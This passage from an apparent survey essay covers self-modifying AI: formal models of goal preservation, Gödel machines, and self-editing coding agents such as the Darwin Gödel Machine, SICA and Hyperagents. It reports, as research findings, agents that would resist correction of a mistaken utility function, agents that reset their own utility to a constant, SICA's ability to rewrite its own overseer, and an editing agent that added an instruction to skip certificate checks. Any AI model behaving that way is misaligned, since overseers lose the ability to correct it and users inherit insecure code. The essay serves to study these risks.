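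Another point in the objection's favour is that a theory's proof of its own soundness would be worthless as evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one about its own soundness. So the lack of such a proof should not make anyone doubt arithmetic.

But the robot already had the successor's complete program and knew that the successor followed the same rule with the same theory. It could not justify the step from "my successor will have proved this" to "this is true", and more facts about the successor do not justify it either. A track record supports that step only if the future resembles the past, which is least certain when the successor is more capable than the robot and will do things the robot never tried. The robot also has to trust its own way of weighing the record. The results on probabilistic trust make this explicit, because they have to assume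 that the agent judges its own future choices well.

So the reply shows that evidence does not settle when an agent may rely on reasoning it has not yet carried out. It does not show that an agent must have proof before it trusts itself. Demski's research description, MATS's *Abram Demski*, treats proving absolute safety from no assumptions as impossible. Its standard is similarly modest: researchers should instead keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion.

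By Kleene's theorem, the robot can obtain its own complete text, including the axioms of *T* and the code that searches for proofs. It can check any proof it has found, line by line. But if *T* is consistent, the robot can't prove in *T* that the search will never find a proof of 0 = 1.

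## When does a change count as self-modification, and when would an agent choose it?

Engineers who offer the delivery robot a new program are clearly offering to change it, but most changes are harder to classify. If the robot finds the east corridor crowded at noon and takes another route the next day, it has changed how it will act, but most people would call this learning rather than self-modification.

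### One policy that covers all the learning

Everitt and colleagues draw the line at the policy, the function that selects an agent's next action from its whole history. In their model each action has two parts:

*a*ₜ = (*w*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁).

Here *w*ₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as turning left, and *p*ₜ₊₁ names the policy that will choose the next action. The agent modifies itself when it names a policy other than its current one. In a variant of the model, the action names a utility function instead of a policy, and the next policy is whichever one does best by that function.

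Program texts are the natural names for policies, and an interpreter runs whichever text the agent picks. Some policies must be unnamed, because if they all had names, each policy would be choosing among all policies, and a counting argument shows that there would then be more policies than names.

Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, does not count as self-modification in this model. It keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Suppose a robot using a simplified version starts with a value of 6 for the east corridor and 5 for the west. It takes the corridor with the higher value, then moves that value halfway towards the result. The robot goes east, the trip scores only 2, and the value for east drops to 4. The next time, it goes west. The table has changed, but the rule "start with 6 and 5, take the higher, move halfway towards each result"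 has not. That rule determines every turn from the robot's history, so the robot has followed one policy throughout.

So whether a change counts as self-modification depends on how much the modeller includes in the policy. If the robot later moves its values only a tenth of the way towards each result, it seems to have changed how it learns. But a longer rule could include when to make that switch, and the robot would then have followed the same rule all along. Everitt and colleagues prove that every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way in the world without ever modifying itself.

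The model's line between self-modification and other changes also differs from the line between structure and state. A robot that trained its own neural network would modify itself in the ordinary sense, because the network's weights are part of the robot's structure. In the model, this training doesn't count as self-modification as long as one policy covers it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a better reason for treating learning separately. An agent evaluates a change to itself by using its present beliefs to predict what will follow. It can't evaluate a change to those beliefs in the same way, because an agent using its present beliefs will always predict that they are the accurate ones. It has to learn instead, by looking back at how well those beliefs fitted its experience.

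### Diaries, wheels and cameras

Suppose the robot writes "Use the goods lift on Fridays" in a diary, then reads the entry on Friday and obeys it. This does not count as self-modification in the model, because writing is an action, reading is a percept, and obeying the diary is part of a policy that stays the same.

The robot might instead write a complete program in the diary and on Friday run whatever it finds there. "Run what the diary contains" is still a single policy, but the model works the same way when the names are program texts. An action picks a text, and an interpreter runs it at the next step. The agent has replaced itself if it is the program, but has only made a note if it is the interpreter. It seems more useful to ask how much of the robot's later behaviour the entry controls. The note about the lift affects one decision a week, whereas the program affects every decision.

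If the robot fits itself with larger wheels, the same command moves it farther. In the model, this counts as a change in how the environment responds, because the robot still issues the same commands in the same circumstances. Anyone who considers the body part of an agent's structure would call it self-modification.

Whether damage counts as self-modification depends on what it affects. If the robot scrapes its camera along a wall, its percepts become blurred, but this isn't self-modification because it still chooses actions in the same way. If the same scrape damages its computer, Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification, like the rover's collision with a rock. They treat deliberate interference with the senses, such as taping a photograph of an empty corridor over the camera, as a separate problem of corrupted evidence.

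Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, 2020) use the same model but warn that self-modification may be impossible to define for real agents. The model assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and changes itself only through special actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that are part of their environment, are made of the same materials as everything around them, and have no well-defined channels for input and output. The delivery robot is such an agent. If its planner runs on a basement server shared with the lifts, there may be no fact about where the robot ends, and therefore no fact about whether a change to the server is a change to the robot.

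Some cases are clear even though the border is vague. Replacing the planner changes the robot on any reasonable view, and moving a chair does not. But a guarantee that an agent will never make a bad self-modification applies only to changes that count as self-modification in the model, and a capable agent might get the same effect in another way.

### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent would choose to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and predicts that it will keep following its current policy, whatever changes it makes. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but predicts that the modified agent will follow the modified policy.

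Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. Its utility function is the latest reward. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function to a constant 1.

Suppose we shorten the game to two moves, make the bug available only on the first, and set the discount factor γ to 0.9. A careful move earns 0.8 on average and a careless one 0.2. The agent makes its first move carefully either way, but must decide whether to reset its utility function at the same time. After a reset, the agent values every second move at 1, so it has no reason to take care, and we assume it doesn't.

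If the agent keeps its utility function, all three ways of valuing the future give 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52. They disagree about the reset:

- The hedonistic agent gives both moves the score they will have after the reset, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90.
- The ignorant agent scores by reward and expects to go on playing carefully, so the total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52.
- The realistic agent scores by reward and expects a careless second move, so the total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98.

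The hedonistic agent resets its utility function, the realistic agent keeps its own, and the ignorant agent has no preference. The designers judge by the reward for playing chess, and a reset always lowers that total to 0.98.

### When agents modify themselves, and when they don't

A theorem for each kind of agent extends this result to games of any length. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), by setting its utility to 1 at every step. It would do this even if it correctly predicted its own later behaviour, because careless moves would also score 1. After the reset, it might protect itself to go on enjoying its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

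According to the theorem about ignorant agents, two plans have the same value if they differ only in a self-modification. The agent therefore may or may not modify itself, and it has no reason to avoid a change that wrecks it.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that do equally well by its original utility function. If a replacement policy would act worse than the original after some percept, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the original, because the agent gives every possible percept some chance of occurring. An optimal agent therefore won't adopt it, and the same argument applies at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same choices.

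The theorem applies only if the modification itself does not affect what the agent expects to perceive or how much utility it gets, so nobody rewards, punishes or otherwise reacts to the modification. The agent must also know what each available policy would do. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may be terrible in situations that never arise.

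Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well almost by definition, since they maximise the quantity used to measure performance. A more informative result is that all the agents' later policies do equally well, however the agents choose between options of equal value.

### The argument for goal preservation

The theorem supports Omohundro's well-known claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a conference summary, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests it should want to burn them. If the agent accepted, it would spend its future destroying what it now values, so by its present values it should refuse.

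Intelligence alone does not lead an agent to preserve its goals. The hedonistic chess player may understand that it will stop playing good chess and still reset its utility function. To preserve its goals, an agent must predict the effects of a change and judge them by its present utility function, and a designer could leave out either step.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent whose goal was to have a stored utility function of zero would do best to change that function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function it never expected to use. And an agent facing a threat might make itself value revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let its enemies see the change so they leave it alone. The theorem about realistic agents does not contradict these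 cases, because its conditions exclude them. In the last case, for example, the enemies react to the modification itself.

Another of Omohundro's examples shows why it matters what the utility function refers to. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in a register that counts its wins, it can stop playing chess and keep adding to the number. It could do this without changing its policy or its utility function, so a guarantee against such changes would not help. Omohundro proposes defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Hibbard develops a similar idea, in which the agent calculates utility from a learned model of its environment, though he demonstrates it only in two small examples.

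Hibbard also proved an earlier version of the result about goal preservation. His agent never changes its policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can't read or write its program, and it would switch only for a strict improvement. If switching to another policy were strictly better now, that policy would also have to do strictly better at some later point, but the agent already picks the best option at that point.

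Hibbard's result depends heavily on the condition about strict improvement. In the chess example, that condition would make even the ignorant agent keep its utility function, because keeping it and changing it both have a value of 1.52. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result shows that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas theirs shows that no optimal policy of a realistic agent does any harm. The stronger result matters for safety because engineers may not control how an agent chooses between equally good policies.

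### What a realistic agent would resist

An agent that protects its utility function will do so even if the function is mistaken. If the delivery robot's designers rewarded speed but forgot to penalize running over people's feet, a realistic robot would have a reason to resist having its utility function corrected.

The robot might also end its own learning. Suppose the designers want it to learn what the staff prefer, so they have its utility function change as it learns. Before each change, the robot judges the future by its current function, so it would prefer to stop learning. The designers could avoid this by giving it one fixed utility function, "do what the evidence shows the staff prefer". New evidence would then change its actions but not its goal. The two designs may behave alike until the robot can modify itself, so it can matter a great deal whether the designers treat a change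 as learning or as self-modification.

For a similar reason, a realistic agent may remove its habit of occasionally acting at random to explore, because it estimates that each random action loses some utility.

### How small errors grow

The result about realistic agents assumes that the first policy is perfect. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens if it is only nearly so. Their agent is realistic, but its first policy may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. Suppose it runs for a while and modifies itself along the way. At step *t* we compare what it can expect to earn from then on with what its original policy would have earned from the same situation. On average, the loss is at most

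min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow over time because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so the agent can accept it as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. The other term, 1/(1 − γ), is the largest possible loss.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is about 0.10 at step 23 and 1.03 at step 45. From step 67 on, it is 10, the most the agent can lose. A less patient agent can deteriorate faster. With γ = 0.5, the agent can lose at most 2, but it may lose all of that by step 9.

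An agent can come close to this worst case. Suppose useful work earns 1 at each step and idling earns nothing. The agent replaces its policy at every step, and the first 66 policies work while all later ones idle. At step 1, the idling counts as a loss of 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. At step 67, the agent could still earn ten units of future utility but will earn none.

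The limit also applies only to the average loss across possible outcomes. An agent with the same tolerance could plan to idle forever from step 2 if it receives a signal that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, but if the signal comes, the agent loses everything from step 2 onward.

At step 1, the total discounted loss is at most ε, so anyone who shares the agent's discounting has no reason to object. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about step 67 as much as step 1.

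It is less clear that self-modification is the cause. A fixed policy that works for 66 steps and then idles does just as badly, and every self-modifying agent has a fixed counterpart that behaves the same way. Tětek and colleagues are worried about the comparison with a fixed policy that stays within ε of the best in every situation, and so must meet that standard again at each step. When an agent can replace its policy, a guarantee about the first policy does not carry over to later ones. Checking each new policy as strictly as the first would restore the guarantee, but nothing in the model does this checking.

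Knowing that it is imperfect would not necessarily protect the agent because, as Tětek and colleagues note, it would have to reason about the flaw with the same flawed optimisation.

### Why errors of knowledge do not grow

The result is different for an agent that chooses perfectly but has an inaccurate utility function or inaccurate beliefs about its environment. If its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one, so its total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. If instead its probability for any event at the next step is off by up to ε, its loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65.

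| Largest loss from this step on | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs about the environment | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An ε of 0.01 limits the whole future loss in the first row but only the error at a single step in the other two, so the three rows don't start from equally serious errors. Only the error in the first row grows. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still picks the best action by that function and accepts only replacements that do the same, so its hundredth policy serves the same slightly wrong goal as its first. This keeps the mistake small, but it also means the agent would resist having it corrected. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too heavily but chooses perfectly.

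These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They assume that no human steps in to correct the agent and that its errors never exceed a fixed limit. Real errors might be tiny most of the time and occasionally very large, and the results don't cover that case.

### Changes that come with labels

In all these models, an agent in effect chooses its modification from a given list of policies or utility functions, and it knows what would follow from each choice. It never has to examine its own program to find out which changes are possible or what they would do. The realistic chess player refuses the reset because it knows, by assumption, that a player with constant utility no longer tries to win.

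An agent doesn't need to examine itself even to stay the same. To keep its policy, it has to output that policy's name along with its move. If the names are program texts, it has to output its own text, which it can do as a quine does, without inspecting anything.

Omohundro, by contrast, predicts in his talk that real systems will want to understand themselves in detail before they change anything, because a mistake could affect their entire future. That is plausible for an agent that doesn't know what a change would do, but the theorems don't support it, because they assume that agents already know. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next thing to fix, so that an agent would have to learn how its actions modify it.

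*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, includes one with whisky and gold that tests whether agents can cope with actions in the world that modify them. According to the paper, earlier theory had mostly left aside cases where the agent does not know the effects beforehand.

Trial and error is a poor way to discover such effects. If the delivery robot installs an unknown update and stops caring about deliveries, it may accurately record the change but no longer have a reason to undo it. Reading the update first would help, though the robot would still face the problem of trusting a successor's reasoning. It could also wait for another robot of the same model to install the update and watch what happens. This would show the robot how the update was likely to affect it, without it having to read its own code.

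## What do self-rewriting programs and networks actually examine?

People who build self-modifying systems can't assume, as the theory of goal preservation does, that an agent already knows what each modification would do. They have to decide which parts of itself the system can read, which parts it can change, and how to choose which changes to keep. Most recent systems read and edit the ordinary program around a language model, but not the model itself.

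### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposed a program that would rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it had proved that the rewrite was useful. The designers supply axioms describing the hardware, the entire initial program and whatever they know about the environment, along with a utility function such as the total reward the machine can expect. According to Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007), a proof searcher in the initial program systematically generates pairs of proofs and programs until a proof shows that its program would rewrite the software in a way that increases utility.

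A Gödel machine therefore starts with a complete description of its hardware and initial code, which it can reason about. As with von Neumann's row of cells, the axioms match the machine because a designer wrote the right ones. If the delivery robot were a Gödel machine and a technician installed a slower processor without changing the axioms, the robot would prove theorems about the old processor.

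The machine can change all of its software, including the proof searcher. If the robot could prove that it would deliver more packages by giving all its computing time to the planner, it would delete the searcher and never rewrite itself again.

Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't accept a small improvement that would prevent a bigger one. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that would save a minute per delivery. If the robot keeps its present program, the search continues and may find a rewrite that saves five minutes. Before switching, the robot must prove that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping its present program, and the value of keeping it includes anything the search might still find.

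This guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function, and it covers only rewrites whose value the machine can prove. The proof search is "asymptotically optimal", but that standard ignores constant factors, so the search could still be a million times too slow. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite itself to remove such slowdowns, but only if it can prove that doing so is useful.

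In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a test-running tool designed for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another, even though the tool might seem certain to help. A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps its initial program. Löb's theorem also creates a difficulty in principle, because the machine can't prove in its own theory that everything its searcher will prove is true.

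### Networks that read and write their own weights

Ten years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber described a neural network with direct access to its own weights. According to *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), every weight had an index, and the network could use special input and output units to select any weight, read it and change it. For example, a network with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights, numbered 0 to 15, so it could select weight 6 by producing the binary number 0110.

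Such a reading counts as self-examination, but a very narrow one. A network with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, and reading one of them gives as little information about what the network does as the number 0.30 gives about the delivery robot.

A single matrix that programs itself avoids a regress because it needs no separate network to change its weights. In an earlier design, a "slow" network learned to set the weights of a "fast" one, but the slow network's own weights stayed fixed after training. Adding a third network to program the slow one, and a fourth to program the third, would still leave the top network with fixed weights.

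The 2022 version changes many weights at once with an outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, −1) give the changes 3, −1, 6 and −2. The network uses its weights to help compute the lists, but it doesn't look up each weight individually.

*Programming Patterns in Dataflow Matrix Machines and Generalized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2016) describes a network with fuller access to its own structure. A special neuron called Self holds the whole matrix of connection weights and passes it to the other neurons as input. They send back changes, which Self adds to the matrix before the next cycle. Because a weight of zero means no connection, these changes can add or remove connections while the network runs.

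None of these networks has to test a change before making it. The 1993 network receives errors or rewards as inputs, and training favours weights that lead to useful changes later. Schmidhuber and his colleagues soon added a "success-story algorithm", which backtracks through earlier modifications and undoes those not followed by a long-term speed-up in reward (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

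The same survey, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, follows this line of work up to 2025, when Kazuki Irie and colleagues used self-referential networks to learn methods for continual learning (taking on new tasks without losing old ones). This research mainly measures how well the networks perform. The 2022 experiments, for instance, used well-known learning tasks, so they don't show what, if anything, the networks learn about their own weights.

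### A model that writes its own lessons

A language model can also change its weights without access to them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes "self-edits", instructions that specify training data and sometimes training settings. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes training text about it. An ordinary program trains the model on this text, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Further training on the self-edits that led to good results makes the model better at writing them.

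After this training, the model's score on the questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. In a second experiment, on simplified visual puzzles, the model also chose settings such as how fast the weights should change and how many times to go through the data.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. Both studies limit self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. The model resembles a student who writes her own flashcards. Studying the cards will change her synapses, but she chooses what to write on them by thinking about the subject.

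Training on SEAL's text worked better than training on text that another model, GPT-4.1, wrote for the same purpose. SEAL's model had been rewarded for writing text that improved its scores. This reward would favour effective text whether or not the model represented anything about its own weights, so the result does not establish that the model has information about itself that GPT-4.1 lacks.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

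Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests where Schmidhuber's design required proofs. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a Python scaffold that gives the model a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The main tests come from SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent has to fix code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects.

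Each of the 80 rounds produces one new agent:

1. **Choosing a parent.** A fixed rule draws an agent from the archive. An agent's chance rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Taken literally, this makes an agent that scores 30 percent and has one child three times as likely to be the parent as an agent that scores 40 percent and has four.
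2. **Diagnosing failures.** The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Editing the code.** The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces the new agent.
4. **Testing.** The new agent tries 10 problems and, if it can still edit code, another 50. If it solves more than 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents, it tries 140 more.
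5. **Archiving.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

At first the editing tool could only show or replace entire files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model pick the best one. The archive helped because worse agents led to some useful changes. In the line that led to the best agent, scores dipped at rounds 4 and 56 before rising again.

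The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score on the full set of problems rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The researchers also ran two ablations, each with one part of the system removed. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so improvements in the agents could not help with later edits. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The second had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both, which is good evidence that agents became better at editing agents as well as at solving the test problems.

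Some of the improvement carried over to different tests. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never worked on those problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its language model, the rule for choosing parents, or how its archive works. The researchers say that such agents could one day rewrite the program that trains the model, but they left this out because it would take too much computing power. Even without it, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

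### SICA and the systems of 2026

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system called SICA. To create each new version, the best agent so far looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and programs it. The agent can change almost everything in its scaffold, including an "overseer", a language model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent has got stuck or strayed from its task.

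The researchers chose the formula that determines which agent is best. With *s* for the score on a problem (between 0 and 1), *c* for the cost in dollars and *t* for the time in seconds, the value is

*U* = 0.5*s* + 0.25(1 − *c*/10) + 0.25(1 − *t*/300),

with *c* counting as at most 10 and *t* as at most 300. An agent that runs out of time gets half of *U*. A correct solution that costs $2 and takes two minutes is worth 0.85. If the same solution ran into the time limit, it would be worth 0.35, less than the 0.425 for a wrong answer that costs $1 and takes one minute. So the formula can favour an agent that gives up quickly over one that is slow but right.

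Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose unevenly from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent. It was 47 percent in round 9, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. With 50 problems, chance alone can easily move a score by several points, and the highest of 16 scores is likely to overstate the agent's true success rate. The overall rise is too large to explain this way, but the exact figure of 53 percent is unreliable.

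SICA improved much less on mathematics and science questions. Its scaffold could pass these to o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, and often did little else. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning and made it worse.

Later systems mostly try to choose parents and edits more intelligently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own, because a mediocre agent may have excellent offspring. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule but gives the agent more evidence when it edits itself. If an agent fails a task that requires searching, editing and testing, that failure alone is not enough to identify which ability is at fault. But if the agent also fails a task that requires only planning and testing, and both failures have the same cause,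 the fault must be in testing. An agent can also compare its log with that of an agent from another line that tried the same task.

Both systems started from the same agent, used the same language model and had the same testing budget:

| Problems solved | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 problems | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

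The two systems' scores on SWE-bench differ by three problems. The gap on Polyglot is more convincing, and it narrowed when the researchers removed either kind of comparison. They acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate, based on twelve runs of each method and on problems not used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the starting scaffold solved 57.4 percent of the Polyglot problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule raised this to 64.0 percent, and a new method that predicts an edit's value before running it reached 65.2 percent. These smaller gains don't contradict the larger ones, because the scaffold was much simpler, with only a prompt and a loop that allowed one retry. But they do suggest that a single impressive run doesn't reliably show what self-editing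 usually achieves.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its authority. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped using the benchmark. It had examined the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models may also have seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

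Faulty tests can't explain why the same model scores 50 percent with one scaffold and 20 percent with another, since both scores come from the same tests. Prior exposure is harder to rule out, because a better scaffold might work partly by helping the model use a solution it has already seen. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement on Polyglot is more persuasive than its SWE-bench score because its developers considered Polyglot less likely to be in the training data.

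### Who evaluates the agent?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that self-improving agents depend on fixed, human-designed loops and that lasting improvement will require them to evaluate and adapt their own learning. They call this "intrinsic metacognitive learning". It has three parts: knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating how well the learning went. The metacognition is extrinsic if a programmer's rule does these jobs.

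Voyager, one of Liu and van der Schaar's examples, is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next, and it did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But it always learns in the same way and never considers whether another way would work better. They expect fixed methods like this to fail when an agent moves to a new kind of task or outgrows the method.

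In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent works out what to fix, but people chose the tests, the rule for selecting parents and the conditions for joining the archive. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues it also depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules.

A fixed loop can fail when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that check permissions before acting. Some of the faster programs remembered an earlier permission and checked again only if a version number had changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced a new way to withdraw permission without changing the version number.

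The researchers ran 48 searches, using parts of existing systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the search kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old test scores, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new conditions, all 48 searches chose a program that passed the updated tests. On a separate set of tests, five of these programs were not fully correct, and three of those were unsafe.

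This supports Liu and van der Schaar's warning about fixed loops, but not their remedy. The improvement came from another fixed rule, to repeat the tests when conditions change, and did not require the agents to reflect on their own learning. The Mendel Gödel Machine also got better results because people redesigned the loop. The claim that lasting improvement requires intrinsic metacognition therefore remains unproven, and Liu and van der Schaar call for more systematic studies.

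Some newer agents can edit the procedure they use to make improvements. In Hyperagents, described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one agent edits both another agent and this procedure. In a security test, some tasks used websites whose identity certificates no independent authority had vouched for. The editing agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds with clean tests.

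If a system can also change how it measures success, its score may rise because the test has become easier. A fixed outside test prevents this, though no automatic test can accept all improvements and reject everything else. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that an agent in sole charge of its own learning might get stuck in an unproductive routine or drift away from human values, and they favour sharing the work between agents and people.

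### The editor that no one reads

The systems differ greatly in how much of themselves they can read:

| System | What it can read of itself | What it can change | What decides whether a change is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Axioms about its hardware and code | All its software | A proof of higher expected utility |
| 1993 weight matrix | Any weight, by index | Any weight | No separate check; training favours useful changes |
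| SEAL | None of its weights | Its weights, through training data and settings | Test results after training |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold code and test logs | Scaffold code | A check that the agent can still edit code; scores then affect which agents become parents |
| SICA | Scaffold code and an archive of results | Scaffold code, including the overseer | A formula for score, cost and time |
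| Mendel Gödel Machine | Scaffold code and logs, including logs from other lines | Scaffold code | Results of the agent and its descendants |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold code, including its improvement procedure | The same code | Benchmark results |

The coding agents examine their own structure when they read their source code, and they can use what they find to change it. They can also assess their past work by reading the logs.

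The language model interprets the logs, chooses which feature to add and writes the code, but the agent never inspects the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have inspected them, because its model ran on the provider's computers and the scaffold sent it text over the internet. Liu and colleagues ran their model on their own hardware, but their method also edits only the scaffold.

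Scores depend heavily on the choice of model. With the Mendel Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, three different models solved 68.3, 50.0 and 45.0 percent of the same 60 problems. The first score, achieved before any self-editing, is higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final result. The two systems used different selections of problems, but most of the difference in their final scores probably comes from the model.

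The logs contain some information about the model. For instance, they show that it tends to replace a whole file when it only needs to change one line, and an agent that adds a better editing tool is responding to this habit. But like the delivery robot's trip records, the logs are evidence about behaviour, and an outsider could use them just as well.

Many of the improvements also help other models. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5 percent of the problems, compared with 19.0 percent for the original scaffold with the same new model. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The edits helped several models, though far from equally, so they were not finely tuned to the workings of the first one. These experiments don't test whether language models can report on their own activations.

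### Working on a successor

Suppose the delivery robot writes part of the planner for next year's robots. The new robots may be much better, but the delivery robot itself does not change. This is work on a successor, and it becomes self-modification only if the robot installs the new planner in itself.

AI companies now use their models in a similar way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, while people supervised the work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

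Earlier reports concerned a narrower measure, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the share at over 90 percent. The phrase "its own code" is misleading if readers take it to mean that Claude rewrites itself. When Claude writes a program that helps to train a later model, Claude's own weights do not change. The later model's weights are produced by training rather than written line by line.

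The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between the two cases. A parent stays in the archive unchanged, so strictly speaking it builds a modified copy. But the copy uses the same language model and most of the same code, so the parent learns a good deal about the copy by reading its own scaffold. By contrast, Claude could read every line of a training program and still learn little about the weights the program will produce.

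People remain closely involved at Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress stalls, AI does more and more of the work while people set its direction, or AI systems come to improve themselves without human help. Anthropic places itself in the second. The third would not require self-examination either, since a model could design, train and test its successors without examining its own weights.

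## Do language models inspect their own internal states?

Language models often reply in detail when users ask what is going on inside them. The reply might describe the network's current activations, a lasting tendency, such as choosing risky bets, or the method the model used to do a sum. None of these replies involves reading the weights or architecture. Unlike Schmidhuber's 1993 network, an ordinary language model cannot select one of its weights and look at it, although it uses its weights to process every word.

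A model's description of its internal state is, on its own, poor evidence that the model inspected that state, because models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts. Researchers have therefore begun to change a model's internal state and check whether its description changes too.

### Four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey proposed that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its internal state meets four criteria.

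| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
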